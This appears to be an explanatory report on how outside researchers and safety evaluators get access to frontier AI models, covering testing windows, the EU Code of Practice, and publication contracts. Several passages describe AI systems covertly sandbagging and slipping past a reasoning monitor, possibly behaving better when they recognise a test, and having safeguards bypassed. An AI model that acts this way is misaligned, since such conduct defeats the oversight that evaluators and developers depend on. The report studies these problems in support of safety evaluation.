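OpenAI's programme has since become clearer but not much faster. It stopped taking applications in November 2024, according to a notice copied into *OpenAI Researcher Access Application Disappeared from SurveyMonkey Apply*, a thread on the company's forum. It reopened on 3 February 2025. According to OpenAI's *Researcher Access Program FAQ*, researchers can get up to $1,000 in credits, which are valid for a year and only for public models. Applicants must be affiliated with a university, another research organisation or a non-profit that does research, in a country where OpenAI offers its API. OpenAI checks that the applicant is genuine and that the proposal fits its priorities, and now promises to email applicants after the review.

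It reviews applications four times a year, and credits arrive four to six weeks later. Some people have had trouble getting them. In *Researcher Access Program application*, another forum thread, a researcher said they won $5,000 in credits on 27 August, had heard nothing by 16 September, and then got only an AI-generated reply from the help desk.

Newer programmes give researchers more money, but not deeper access. OpenAI's Safety Fellowship runs from 14 September 2026 to 5 February 2027, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI launched a safety fellowship*. Fellows get a stipend, computing power and mentoring, but no access to OpenAI's internal systems. Anthropic funds and mentors its fellows for four months and accepts people without previous experience. It expects fellows to work mainly with public APIs and open-source models. More than 80% of its earlier fellows produced papers.

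A bounty scheme pays for one kind of finding. In April 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* offered $25,000 to the first person to find a single prompt that would make the model answer five dangerous biology questions. OpenAI invited testers it had already vetted and took new applicants on a rolling basis, all under a non-disclosure agreement. According to OpenAI's *Bio Bug Bounty*, only GPT-5.6 has been in scope since late July.

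Other free access has little to do with testing. R&D World's *OpenAI debuts ChatGPT for Academic Researchers* describes a scheme that offers 100,000 academics model access, training and support for their scientific work. Anthropic's AI for Science programme gives credits to scientists the company picks "in its sole discretion", after a check that the project wouldn't create biological dangers. Anthropic's August 2026 rules also let it use recipients' names, photographs and voices in advertising, anywhere and forever, without paying or asking them. Competition rules often contain such a clause, but here it means that scientists who accept credits may end up promoting the company.

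| Programme | Who decides, and how fast | What researchers get | Which models | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Red Teaming Network | OpenAI, project by project | Pay for time worked | Unreleased and released | Closed to applicants since December 2023 |
| OpenAI early access | OpenAI; one team was testing 11 days after the deadline | API access | Unreleased | Closed since January 2025 |
| OpenAI Researcher Access Program | OpenAI, quarterly, with credits 4–6 weeks later | Up to $1,000 in credits | Released | Open in August 2026 |
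| OpenAI Safety Fellowship | OpenAI, up to 12 weeks after the deadline | Stipend, computing, mentoring, credits | No internal systems | Runs until February 2027 |
| OpenAI bio bounty | OpenAI, rolling | Up to $25,000 for a success | GPT-5.6 since late July 2026 | Rolling applications in 2026 |
| Anthropic researcher access | Anthropic, monthly | $1,000 in credits | Released | Open in 2024 |
| Anthropic Fellows | Anthropic; January deadline for May and July starts | Four months' funding and mentoring | Mainly public APIs and open-source models | New cohorts in 2026 |
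| US research-computing pilot | National Science Foundation | Donated credits and computing | Released | Open in 2024 |

### Decision times and launch dates

Suppose a developer gives outsiders one to three weeks to test a model before launch. A researcher who applies the day testing opens and waits four to six weeks for an answer will hear back one to five weeks after testing ends, when the model is probably public. To start on time, the researcher would have to apply four to six weeks before testing opens, often before the developer has told any outsiders that the model exists.

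OpenAI's quarterly reviews make the wait much longer. Applicants wait an average of 6.5 weeks for the next review and about 5 more for the credits, or 11.5 weeks in total. Someone who has just missed a review waits up to 19 weeks. Neither total includes the review itself. The four to six weeks that Harrington and Vermeulen reported may also have been too low, since the notice copied into the forum thread shows that OpenAI was already reviewing applications quarterly before November 2024. These delays don't affect the testing of unreleased models, because the credits don't cover them.

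Outside researchers don't always need a standing relationship with the developer to test a model before launch. The Spanish team got in through an open call. OpenAI took applications for three weeks, and the team was testing o3-mini 11 days after the deadline. The model was released only six weeks after the call opened. This schedule was possible because OpenAI invited applications before it was ready to hand over the model.

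The team also benefited from having a working tool and more than a third of its prompts before it applied. Nine days would have been very little time for researchers who still had to design an evaluation, and new evaluations were one of the two things OpenAI had asked for.

So a developer can bring in newcomers in time if it opens the call early enough or vets people before it has a model to share. The Red Teaming Network was a sensible way to vet people early. But it has taken no applications for three years, so it favours people who were already established in 2023, and many of today's safety researchers were not.

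### Suspended accounts and legal risk

Researchers who don't want to wait can test a public model without asking the developer, but they may lose their accounts. Developers' usage policies forbid generating harmful content, which is what red teamers try to do. The company sees only the prompts, so it can't easily tell a safety researcher asking for bomb instructions from a criminal.

Longpre and colleagues found that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended the accounts of people doing public-interest research, though Harrington and Vermeulen thought such cases were fairly rare. Midjourney repeatedly closed the accounts of researchers testing whether its image generator reproduced copyrighted material, and kept their subscription fees. OpenAI now tells suspended researchers to appeal through its help centre. It gives researchers no exemption in advance, and its FAQ gives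 no deadline for a decision.

Researchers also face some legal risk. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it a crime to access a computer without authorisation or to exceed authorised access, and it also lets companies sue. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court read the Act narrowly, holding that people entitled to use a database don't violate the Act by using the database for an improper purpose. By that reasoning, a researcher who types forbidden prompts into a properly registered account has arguably only breached the terms of service. But Harrington and Vermeulen considered the point unsettled for AI, and a university's lawyers may not want their institution to be the test case. In 2022 the Justice Department promised not to prosecute good-faith security research, but companies can still sue, and the promise may not cover someone who is trying to make a chatbot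 produce hate speech.

Longpre and colleagues proposed a safe harbour, a promise of protection for researchers who act in good faith and follow set rules. The legal part would protect them from lawsuits, and the technical part would protect their accounts. Researchers would register their identity and research plan in advance, and if the company's monitoring flagged an account, staff would compare its activity with the plan. Longpre and colleagues also wanted guaranteed response times and independent reviewers to hear appeals.

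In 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic already offered legal protection for security research, such as looking for ways to break into their systems, although Anthropic kept the right to decide what counted as good faith. Neither clearly extended that protection to safety research on the model's behaviour. The technical part is harder because a criminal can also register a respectable plan, so the developer has to check who is registering, which creates another queue. But researchers could go through this check once, long before a launch, instead of repeating it for each model.

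### Taking the choice away from developers

Harrington and Vermeulen argued that developers should not have the final say over which researchers get special access, including access before release. They discussed several ways to change this.

Liang, Bommasani, Creel and Reich suggested a review board in a 2022 Stanford University article. Researchers would submit their goals, an ethics statement and the type of access they needed, and the board would recommend proposals to the developer. The developer could still refuse, so the board's influence would depend on how embarrassing it was to reject a project independent experts had endorsed.

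Longpre and colleagues go further, proposing that several organisations each hold an access key, authorise researchers in their own networks to use it, and take responsibility for any misuse. A researcher whom one organisation disliked could try another. This design also suits a short testing window best, since each organisation could vet its researchers months ahead and give them access on the day the model was ready.

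Article 40 of the European Union's Digital Services Act requires very large online platforms to give researchers data they request to study risks to society. A platform may refuse only if it doesn't have the data, or if sharing it would seriously endanger the platform's security or confidential information. The rule could cover AI products that such a platform offers. By early 2024, the campaign groups AlgorithmWatch and AI Forensics had used it to ask Microsoft for data, including on how the public used its Copilot chatbot. But the rule gives researchers data about a service, not a model to test. If lawmakers copied it for unreleased models, developers could probably refuse most requests by citing confidentiality, because nearly everything about an unreleased model is confidential.

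The most obvious reason for developers to resist these schemes is the risk of leaks. They don't want competitors to learn what a model can do before launch, and the Sora protest showed that invited testers may hand their access to the public. Under a proposal from OpenMined, a group that develops privacy tools, a researcher writes a test against a mock version of the system, the developer runs the code on the real one, and the researcher gets only the results. This prevents most leaks, but the developer sees every test in advance, and researchers have to trust the developer to run it on the right model.

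Security is a stronger objection when researchers ask for model versions without safeguards, because those versions could help someone cause serious harm. Harrington and Vermeulen would restrict the deepest access to vetted or accredited people, in some cases at a secure site. Most behavioural tests need only prompts and answers, so security is a weak argument against giving more people black-box access.

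The last objection is staff time. An outside body could take over reading the applications, which the developer now seems to neglect, but it could not do all the work. Arrieta and colleagues had to guess why OpenAI's system was rejecting their prompts, and only someone at OpenAI could have told them. The outside body would also need money and experts. Harrington and Vermeulen accepted that few people were qualified, and suggested adding the job to existing institutions, such as the National Science Foundation or the EU's AI Office.

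They also doubted that developers would cooperate voluntarily, since some had been slow to give even the British government early access. They thought a law might be necessary. For pre-release testing, such a law would have to make developers tell the outside body when a model was coming. Otherwise, however well the body chose its researchers, it might not learn of a model until the day it launched.

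## How much time and access do safety evaluators get?

Developers invite specialist evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research, so these groups don't have to wait months for API credits, but they often get a week or less with the model. The European Union's Code of Practice, which most large Western developers have signed, gives 20 business days (four weeks) as an appropriate time for most evaluations. In the table below, only the GPT-5 window clearly opened that long before release.

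### Documented testing windows

The figures are scattered across system cards and evaluators' reports. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by the Substack writer miclchen, collects those published up to April 2026. miclchen compiled the list with Claude Opus 4.6, spot-checked and corrected it, and advises readers to check the originals. Most entries quote a system card or a METR report.

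For Claude Sonnet 4.5, *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) also reports that Apollo Research and UK AISI had less than a week. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that compares AI companies' safety practices, gives the same starting date for UK AISI as the table. The last row of the table comes from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026).

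The table lists access (when or for how long an evaluator could use the model) separately from the time the evaluator spent testing. A dash means miclchen's list doesn't give the figure.

| Model and release | Evaluator | Access | Time spent testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini, September 2024 | METR | From 15 days before release | 12 days |
| o1-preview, September 2024 | METR | From 9 days before release | 6 days |
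| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | 7 days, with an earlier checkpoint | – |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | METR | – | Mostly one week |
| o3 and o4-mini, April 2025 | METR | – | 15 days (OpenAI) or three weeks (METR) |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | From 28 days before release | Three weeks |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | UK AISI | From 7 days before release | Less than a week |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | Apollo Research | Less than a week | – |
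| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | METR | From 4 November | Two weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | UK AISI | From 11 days before release | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | CAISI | One week | At least 2–3 days of red teaming |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | UK AISI | 3 working days | – |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | CAISI | One week | – |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | Apollo Research | From 12 days before release | Less than 12 days |
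| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio | – | 8 days, with two checkpoints |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | UK AISI | – | "Limited" |

These numbers aren't all in the same unit. SecureBio's eight days with GPT-5.5, from 2 to 9 April, included the Easter weekend, so only six were weekdays. OpenAI's 15 days for o3 and METR's three weeks may be the same period, since three weeks contain 15 working days.

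Counting from first access to release can also overstate how long an evaluator had a model. METR got its first GPT-5 checkpoint on 10 July 2025, 20 weekdays before the release on 7 August, but it shared preliminary results on 1 August, after 17 weekdays. miclchen couldn't tell whether METR kept its access until the release. The Future of Life Institute found that no outside evaluator had GPT-5 continuously for more than three weeks, which suggests that METR didn't.

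The developer also needs time after the tests to act on the results. METR stopped testing o1-preview three days before OpenAI released it. Anthropic described its arrangement with evaluators for Sonnet 4.5 as "fairly short notice".

The longest reported testing periods are the hardest to check. In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute compared eight developers, partly from their own survey answers. Google reported giving an outside evaluator three to five weeks with Gemini 2.5 Pro, and xAI reported more than five weeks with Grok 4. Neither company named its evaluators, so nobody can ask them to confirm these figures. The Chinese developer Z.ai named a state-affiliated research academy as its tester, but the comparison doesn't include how long the testing lasted. The Institute found no mention of outside testing for Meta's Llama 4, DeepSeek's R1 or Alibaba's Qwen3-Max.

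Evaluators don't seem to have gotten much more time with the models of autumn 2026, although these are more dangerous. UK AISI examined whether people could monitor GPT-6 Astra by reading its written reasoning. It finished four fairly simple tests but could not complete those in which Astra works as an agent, taking many steps on its own. It could therefore report that Astra had abilities that might help it evade monitoring, but not whether it would succeed. Anthropic gave UK AISI no time with the successor to Mythos 5 before release.

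### Why Apollo Research did not assess Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 on 5 February 2026. Apollo Research received a first checkpoint on Saturday, 24 January, and a second on Monday, 26 January. It then declined to give a formal assessment. According to the system card, which miclchen quotes, Apollo expected to need "a significant amount of time" to develop the necessary experiments. Apollo has indicated that it had less than the 12 days between the first checkpoint and the launch.

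A typical Apollo test puts the model in an invented situation where it could gain something by deceiving people, and records what it does. If the model recognises the test, its good behaviour is weak evidence of how it would behave elsewhere. Charnock and colleagues note that Apollo had already raised this concern about Sonnet 4.5, whose low rates of deception might have come partly from knowing that it was being tested. To solve this problem, an evaluator has to build situations that the model believes are real, and check that it believes this, rather than run the old tests more often.

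Apollo could have run its existing tests and published a score with a warning. Its refusal was more useful to careful readers, since launch coverage tends to repeat scores without the warnings. But it left Anthropic to decide on the release without a formal finding from one of the few groups that specialise in scheming.

### What each kind of access can detect

Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether a model could help an amateur grow a dangerous virus.

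An evaluator with black-box access who prompts a model for dangerous information will probably get a refusal. The evaluator can rephrase the request or try known tricks for getting past safeguards. This will reveal weak safeguards, but not what information the model contains. The evaluator also can't try more than a tiny fraction of all possible prompts. Charnock and colleagues add that this kind of testing has proved unreliable for finding backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that a particular trigger sets off.

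Evaluators who can switch off the filters around a model can tell whether a refusal came from a filter or from the model itself. The Spanish team that tested o3-mini could not make this distinction.

Evaluators can compare a model's answers with an expert's if they have a helpful-only version. Otherwise they have to guess whether the model could have correctly answered the questions it refused, and that guess can determine whether its score passes a warning threshold. OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra 60 questions on the practical knowledge needed to create biological threats, with a warning threshold of 80%. Astra scored 63% if refusals counted as wrong and 90% if they counted as right.

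Reasoning traces can reveal sandbagging (underperforming on purpose), but they have become less dependable. OpenAI told Astra to do badly on a test of dangerous knowledge and to hide it. An automated monitor that read only the reasoning caught less than 11% of the questions Astra got wrong on purpose, compared with nearly all of those the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, got wrong on purpose. OpenAI concluded that it probably couldn't reliably catch Astra if the model tried to sandbag covertly.

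Fine-tuning means training the model further on the evaluator's own examples. It can bring out knowledge that ordinary prompting misses, and it lets evaluators test how easily someone could train the refusals away. This matters most for models that customers can fine-tune or download. Evaluators with similarly deep access might see log-probabilities, which show how likely the model was to produce each word or part of a word. If a model gives a dangerous one-word answer once in 2,000 tries, an evaluator would need thousands of tries to measure that rate by repeating the question, but can read it almost directly from the log-probabilities.

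Access to a model's weights, the numbers set during training, lets an evaluator look for internal patterns that go with lying or sandbagging, even when the model's written reasoning looks innocent. The evaluator can also alter the model's internal state to bring out hidden behaviour. Charnock and colleagues found that these methods had worked well on open models, but that no outside evaluator had tried them on a closed one by January 2026. A developer can let evaluators run such tests through an interface or on its own premises, without handing over the weights.

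Internal documents let the evaluator check the company's claims. Training records might show whether the model studied virology papers, and the company's own test results might contradict the evaluator's. For one report, OpenAI assured METR that its findings did not contradict the company's internal results, but METR had to take OpenAI's word for it. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to see governance records and interview staff too. They propose four levels of assurance, and at the highest an auditor could rule out serious deception by the company. They think the top two are not yet feasible.

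### Three proposed levels

Charnock and colleagues sort these kinds of access into three levels so that developers and evaluators can briefly describe what an evaluation involved. They use "black-box" more broadly than this reference does. They count access to helpful-only versions and reasoning traces as black-box because the evaluator still sees only text.

| Level | What the evaluator can do with the model | What the developer tells it | Time | Suitable for |
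|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Prompt it, including checkpoints and helpful-only versions; read reasoning traces; switch filters off | System prompt, topics in the training data, list of safeguards, brief statements about internal tests | At least 20 business days | Minor updates and low-risk models |
| AL2 | Also fine-tune it, see log-probabilities and see how the filters respond | Also the methods behind the internal tests | At least 20 business days | Large jumps in ability |
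| AL3 | Also inspect and change its internal state | Also full internal test reports and details of the training data | More than 20 business days | The biggest jumps, or releases that depend on the result |

They consider AL1 the minimum under the EU's Code and AL2 "clearly within reach" for leading companies. OpenAI gave some GPT-5 testers a helpful-only version without filters, which is most of the model access in AL1, but for at most three weeks. Google gave its Gemini 2.5 Pro evaluators more time but less access, at most the ordinary model with its filters off.

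Time and access only partly substitute for each other. An evaluator with log-probabilities needs fewer samples, so it can finish some tests sooner. But deeper access also takes extra time to use, and an evaluator with three days won't get through a thick file of internal documents.

Deeper access brings risks besides the misuse of helpful-only versions. Evaluators who can see log-probabilities may be able to work out parts of the model's design, and those who work for several companies could carry secrets between them. Charnock and colleagues think developers can handle most of this with confidentiality agreements, temporary accounts, activity logs and on-site testing, as other industries do. These precautions take up staff time, which is scarce just before a launch. The security risks are a better reason to limit the depth of access than its length, since a tester who only sends prompts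 is not much more of a risk in the fourth week than in the first.

### The EU Code of Practice

Among model developers, the EU's AI Act puts the strictest duties on those whose models have "systemic risk". It presumes this risk in any model whose training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The European Commission published a Code of Practice on 10 July 2025 to help developers comply. According to the Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, signing is voluntary, but a developer that doesn't sign must show another way that it complies with the Act.

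The Code's chapter on safety and security, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, sets the rules on outside testing. Before putting a model with systemic risk on the market, a signatory must assess at least four dangers: weapons of mass destruction, loss of human control, large cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. The company's own staff must test the model for these risks, and so must independent outside evaluators, unless one of two exemptions applies.

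One exception covers a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than an existing model that counts as safe. The new model must score no higher on tests of general ability and of the ability that creates the risk in question, although the developer may ignore minor increases that don't materially raise the risk. The developer must also not foresee any materially different way the model could cause harm, or know of any other difference that would make it materially more dangerous. A cheaper, weaker version of last year's model could easily qualify. A company's most capable model to date usually shouldn't, and it is hard to see how GPT-6 Astra could have qualified on cyberattack risk, given its Critical rating. The developer makes this judgment itself but has to justify it to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models.

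The other exemption applies if the developer looks for qualified evaluators early and fails to find any. The Code suggests a public call that stays open for 20 business days. If the search fails, the developer must account for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. This exemption could become a loophole, since a developer may set demanding security conditions and then find that few evaluators meet them. A developer that runs such a call and then allows 20 business days for testing has to open the call about eight weeks before launch.

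Evaluators must get "adequate" access, information, time and other resources. Access may include the model's internal state, its reasoning traces and the version with the fewest safeguards. Information may include the system prompt, relevant training data and earlier test results. Both lists are qualified by "as appropriate", so developers and evaluators can disagree about which items are required. Developers must also provide enough computing power and engineering help, and may not store or analyse the evaluators' prompts and results without permission.

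The Code gives 20 business days as an example of what is appropriate "for most systemic risks and model evaluation methods", so a signatory that allows less has not automatically broken it. The period is also meant to cover designing, debugging, running and analysing the tests, so a developer might argue that some of it can pass before the evaluator has the model. Still, the figure has some support in AEF-1, a separate industry standard for evaluators, which says that testing a substantially new system often takes at least 20 business days.

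The duties continue after release. Signatories must give an adequate number of outside evaluators free access to the model's most capable version, its reasoning traces and the version with the fewest safeguards, unless the model is similarly safe or safer. They must also publish their criteria for choosing among applicants. These duties could help academic researchers who now wait months on their applications, but only once the model is public.

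Signatories report to the AI Office on the access and resources they gave to outside evaluators and why they chose those evaluators. If they used none, they must explain which exemption applied. The report is due by the day of release, but a developer acting in good faith can send a short version first and the rest, which can include the details of the outside testing, up to 15 business days later.

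By August 2026, 21 companies had signed the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI had signed only the safety and security chapter. The European Commission did not list Meta, DeepSeek, Alibaba or Z.ai as signatories.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties on developers began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for the first year. Anthropic had signed the Code but could not yet be fined when it gave UK AISI three working days with Opus 4.6. The short access period doesn't prove that Anthropic broke the Code, since other evaluators may have had longer.

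EU rules on AI models become enforceable on 2 August 2026 (Euronews, *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?*, 2026). The AI Office's new powers let it demand documents, evaluate models itself, require access for those evaluations, order companies to correct problems, and impose fines (高, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, 2026). The fines can reach 3% of global turnover or €15 million, according to Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

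*EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the EU AI Office's evaluation unit has 36 staff. The experts who led the drafting of the safety chapter had called for 100 in the Office's AI safety unit, along with faster hiring and better pay. A unit that small can check whether developers gave outside evaluators enough time, but it could not replace those evaluators.

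The Office took its first formal step on 24 August, when it sent requests for information to developers, with extra questions for those whose models carry systemic risk (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). On 11 September, after incidents involving OpenAI's agents, a Commission spokesman said the Act was "fully enforced" and that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models in extreme cases. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, notes that the Commission had not previously raised a recall publicly in connection with specific incidents. A recall is a poor tool for addressing a short testing window because the model is already out. Questions about time and access would do more good if developers expected them before every launch.

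### A fault in one conversation in 2,000

An invented example shows how much the number of days can matter. Suppose a model has a serious fault that appears in one conversation in 2,000, and a team of evaluators runs 300 conversations a day. The chance that the fault appears at least once in *d* days is

P = 1 − (1 − 1/2,000)^(300*d*)

| Working days | Conversations | Chance of seeing the fault |
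|---|---|---|
| 3 | 900 | 36% |
| 5 | 1,500 | 53% |
| 10 | 3,000 | 78% |
| 15 | 4,500 | 89% |
| 20 | 6,000 | 95% |

The team will probably miss the fault if it has three days, but in 20 days it will probably see it about three times, which gives it some chance of working out the cause. If the public has a million conversations a day with the model, a fault that occurs in one of every 2,000 will appear about 500 times a day.

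A clean result also means less after a short test. If a team finds no fault in 900 conversations, it can say with 95% confidence only that the fault appears less than about once in 300 conversations. After 6,000 clean conversations, it can say less than once in 2,000.

The calculation assumes that the conversations are independent, that the fault is equally likely in each one, that the model doesn't change during the test and that the team recognises the fault whenever it appears. Real tests rarely meet all of these conditions. If the team recognises the fault only half the time it appears, its chance of finding it falls to 20% in three days and 78% in 20 days. If the team spends its first two days setting up, a three-day window leaves one day of testing and a 14% chance, while a 20-day window leaves 18 days and a 93% chance.

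Evaluators can also do better than the table suggests, because a skilled team looks where it expects trouble rather than picking conversations at random. If the fault appears in 1 in 200 of the conversations they choose, they have a 99% chance of finding it within three days.

### Can automation and earlier checkpoints make up for short windows?

A developer could reply that a team with good software can run many more than 300 conversations a day. At 2,000 a day, the team would reach the same 95% in three days. The Spanish researchers ran more than 10,000 prompts on o3-mini in nine days. Short tests can also find serious problems. UK AISI found a way past GPT-5.5's cybersecurity safeguards in six hours of expert red teaming, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026).

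An evaluator that already has its questions, software and a reliable way to score the answers can test a new model in a few days. Charnock and colleagues say that one to three weeks is enough to find obvious weaknesses with existing tools. AI agents that write and debug test software should also shorten the preparation, so four weeks may now be more than some evaluators need.

But automation mainly increases the number of conversations, which isn't always what evaluators need. Ten thousand variations on one idea are less informative than 10,000 independent attempts. Tests of agents can take hours each, and a person may have to read the results to tell whether the model or the software failed. Developers also limit how fast evaluators can send prompts. Google and xAI both told the Future of Life Institute that their evaluators had limits, though higher ones than the public.

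Automation helps least when the model can recognise a test. If a fault never appears under test conditions, running more conversations won't reveal it. Apollo needed new experiments for Opus 4.6, and faster software would have helped only if it made them quicker to design.

Six hours were enough for UK AISI to find the weakness in GPT-5.5, but evaluators also need to test again after a repair, and a schedule with only one test doesn't allow that. After UK AISI reported the weakness, OpenAI changed the safeguards and said that its own external red teaming had confirmed the fix. UK AISI was unable to verify the final configuration.

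Access to earlier checkpoints solves part of this problem. Evaluators can build and debug their tests on an unfinished version, then repeat them on the version the developer plans to release. OpenAI gave outside testers of GPT-5 both early checkpoints and the final candidates. A long testing window practically requires this approach, because a model can change a good deal in the last 20 business days before launch.

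Developers risk treating results from an early version as results for the final one. Brundage and colleagues warn that even an accurate finding can become misleading within days or weeks as a system changes. Late training may add an ability or remove a refusal, and if the developer attaches its filters last, evaluators cannot test them on an early checkpoint. Readers of a system card therefore need to know whether the tested version was the one released. xAI reported that its evaluators tested the released version of Grok 4 in their final round.

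A workable schedule would give evaluators about four weeks to test successive checkpoints, with the last several days reserved for the release candidate with its finished safeguards. The developer would have to tell evaluators what had changed since the previous checkpoint, so they could repeat the tests whose results were most likely to change. It would also have to leave the model unchanged during those tests.

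## Can evaluators stay independent and publish what they find?

An evaluator that gets enough time and access may still need the developer's permission to publish its findings. Its contract sets the terms, and developers usually keep these contracts secret. OpenAI published excerpts from some of its contracts in November 2025. They give the company broad power to stop publication, which it seems to have used sparingly so far.

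### What OpenAI's contracts allow

The excerpts come at the end of OpenAI's post about its outside testing. The evaluator is a "Supplier" in one and a "Researcher" in another, so the excerpts probably come from different agreements. OpenAI describes them as illustrative, and the full contracts may contain other important terms.

The supplier terms make the contract itself confidential, along with the evaluator's own work and anything the evaluator learns about OpenAI's business, products or research. An evaluator therefore needs permission even to tell readers whether OpenAI could have blocked its report. The usual exceptions cover information that is already public, that the evaluator already had, or that it properly got from someone else.

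A separate definition covers models that the public can't use, and makes confidential both their outputs and any work the evaluator produces with them. It includes every version and snapshot that OpenAI hasn't released by the date the evaluator wants to publish. A launch lifts this restriction for the public version, but not for helpful-only models and early checkpoints, which are often the versions that evaluators learn most from. For example, an evaluator might find that the helpful-only version can guide a novice through growing a virus, while the version being launched refuses. After launch, the definition would still cover the helpful-only version's guidance but no longer the refusal.

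The supplier may use its work for non-commercial research and publication, but only after OpenAI has reviewed the text and approved it in writing. OpenAI says it reviews for confidentiality and factual accuracy, but the excerpts don't limit it to those grounds. They also set no deadline for an answer, so a company could keep an accurate but awkward report out of the launch-week news by delaying approval.

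The terms for researchers are looser. A researcher can publish non-commercial work on the released version of a model without approval, but not results from versions that were never released. Confidentiality also ends two years after OpenAI discloses the information, unless it is a trade secret, which stays confidential for as long as it remains one. A tester who learned something confidential about GPT-5 in July 2025 could discuss it from July 2027, ten months after the release of GPT-6 Astra. A trade secret is, roughly, information that is valuable because competitors don't have it and that its owner takes care to protect. Details of how OpenAI trains a model could easily qualify. It is less clear whether a checkpoint's dangerous answer would, and an evaluator who guessed wrong could face a lawsuit.

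Researchers may also disclose what a law or court order requires if they try to limit the disclosure and let OpenAI take part in the proceedings. The excerpts contain no exception for dangers the public urgently needs to know about. They also don't cover payment, but OpenAI promises in the post itself that payment never depends on results.

METR needed approval from OpenAI's communications and legal staff for both its November 2025 report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and its June 2026 report on GPT-5.6 Sol. In the later report, METR (2026) said it had an informal understanding with OpenAI that the review was for confidentiality and intellectual property, and that the review had not led it to change any conclusions or soften its tone. METR was also free to publish anything that depended only on information that had since become public, but OpenAI could legally block conclusions about risk that depended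 on non-public information. METR therefore warned the public not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

### The developers' case for review

METR thinks some developer review is very reasonable. A developer will share more technical detail if it knows the detail won't be published by accident. Without any review, it might protect its secrets by giving evaluators only black-box access, and the public would learn less.

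Review can also catch mistakes. An evaluator who has had a model for a week may mistake a broken test setup for a weakness in the model, and the developer's engineers might spot the error quickly. Some accurate findings are dangerous to publish, such as a way past a safeguard that the developer hasn't fixed yet. Evaluators in biology agree. SecureBio withholds hazardous material from its reports and consults academics, civil society and governments about what is too dangerous to publish.

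Brundage and colleagues also mention that companies can suffer bad press for reporting safety incidents. If the developer that discloses the most gets the worst press, its competitors learn to disclose less. A developer might reasonably want the chance to add context before an evaluator publishes its report.

These are good reasons to let a developer see a draft, correct errors and remove specific secrets, but much weaker reasons to give it a general right of approval. A developer could protect its secrets just as well under a contract that listed the permitted grounds for redaction, set a deadline of, say, ten days, and sent disputes to an arbitrator. Brundage and colleagues favour arbitration. They would also let companies respond to draft findings, and would record the companies' objections so that readers can see how the auditor dealt with them. The evaluator should also be free to tell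 readers whether the redactions affect its conclusions.

METR has had this last freedom in practice. Readers asked whether the redactions in its GPT-5 report had changed its conclusions, and Sato, of METR's staff, replied that they hadn't. METR had removed some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, details of the assurances that OpenAI had given, and some context about an interim report.

### Other developers, and evaluators without names

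Less is known about other companies' terms. Brundage and colleagues found that evaluators almost always work under confidential contracts negotiated case by case, and that regulators and the public rarely see their terms on scope, access or publication. OpenAI therefore looks restrictive partly because it published some of its terms, and its competitors' terms could be more or less restrictive.

Anthropic names many of its evaluators, which at least lets readers look for their reports. It also let METR read the unredacted version of an Anthropic safety document and tell the public whether the redactions in the published version were reasonable. This kind of check makes it harder for a company to use confidentiality as an excuse for hiding bad news, while still keeping its secrets private.

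Brundage and colleagues write that Google DeepMind often mentions outside assessment without naming the assessors. They couldn't tell whether those assessors were allowed to discuss their work. xAI didn't name its evaluators for Grok 4 either. Readers can't check whether an unnamed evaluator is competent, who pays it, whether it owns shares in the developer, or whether the developer summarised its findings fairly. If Anthropic had kept Eleos AI Research anonymous, outsiders would have had no report to compare with the summary that Anthropic had to correct in the Mythos Preview system card.

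A developer may sometimes have a good reason to withhold an evaluator's name, for example if the evaluator's staff work on weapons and could become targets for foreign spies. This can't explain why a developer would routinely withhold all of its evaluators' names.

### Why an evaluator might soften a report without being threatened

Evaluators need access to the next model as well as the current one, and developers decide whether to give it. Suppose an evaluator has found a fault and told the developer about it in private. Publishing has some further value, *V*, because customers could protect themselves and other developers could look for the same fault. But it may also raise the chance that the developer won't invite the evaluator back, by an amount *p*. If future access is worth *A*, the evaluator expects to lose more than it gains when

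*p* × *A* > *V*

As an invented example, suppose the developer will release eight models in the next two years and early access to each is worth 5 points to the evaluator's work, or 40 points in total. A serious finding with a publication value of 10 points is worth publishing unless it raises the risk of losing that access by more than 25 percentage points. For a minor criticism worth 2 points, the limit is 5 percentage points. If the developer also pays fees that matter to the evaluator as much as the access does, the evaluator has 80 points to lose and both limits halve.

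| Finding | Value of publishing | Highest acceptable added risk, access only | Highest acceptable added risk, access and fees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor criticism | 2 | 5 points | 2.5 points |
| Serious fault | 10 | 25 points | 12.5 points |
| Extreme danger | 50 | Any | 62.5 points |

On these numbers, an evaluator that doesn't depend on the developer's fees would report an extreme danger publicly even if it were certain to lose its access. Evaluators are much more likely to leave out minor criticisms. A report could therefore be right about the main risk and still make the company look better than it should, because the evaluator omitted a dozen small complaints, none of which was worth a dispute with the developer on its own.

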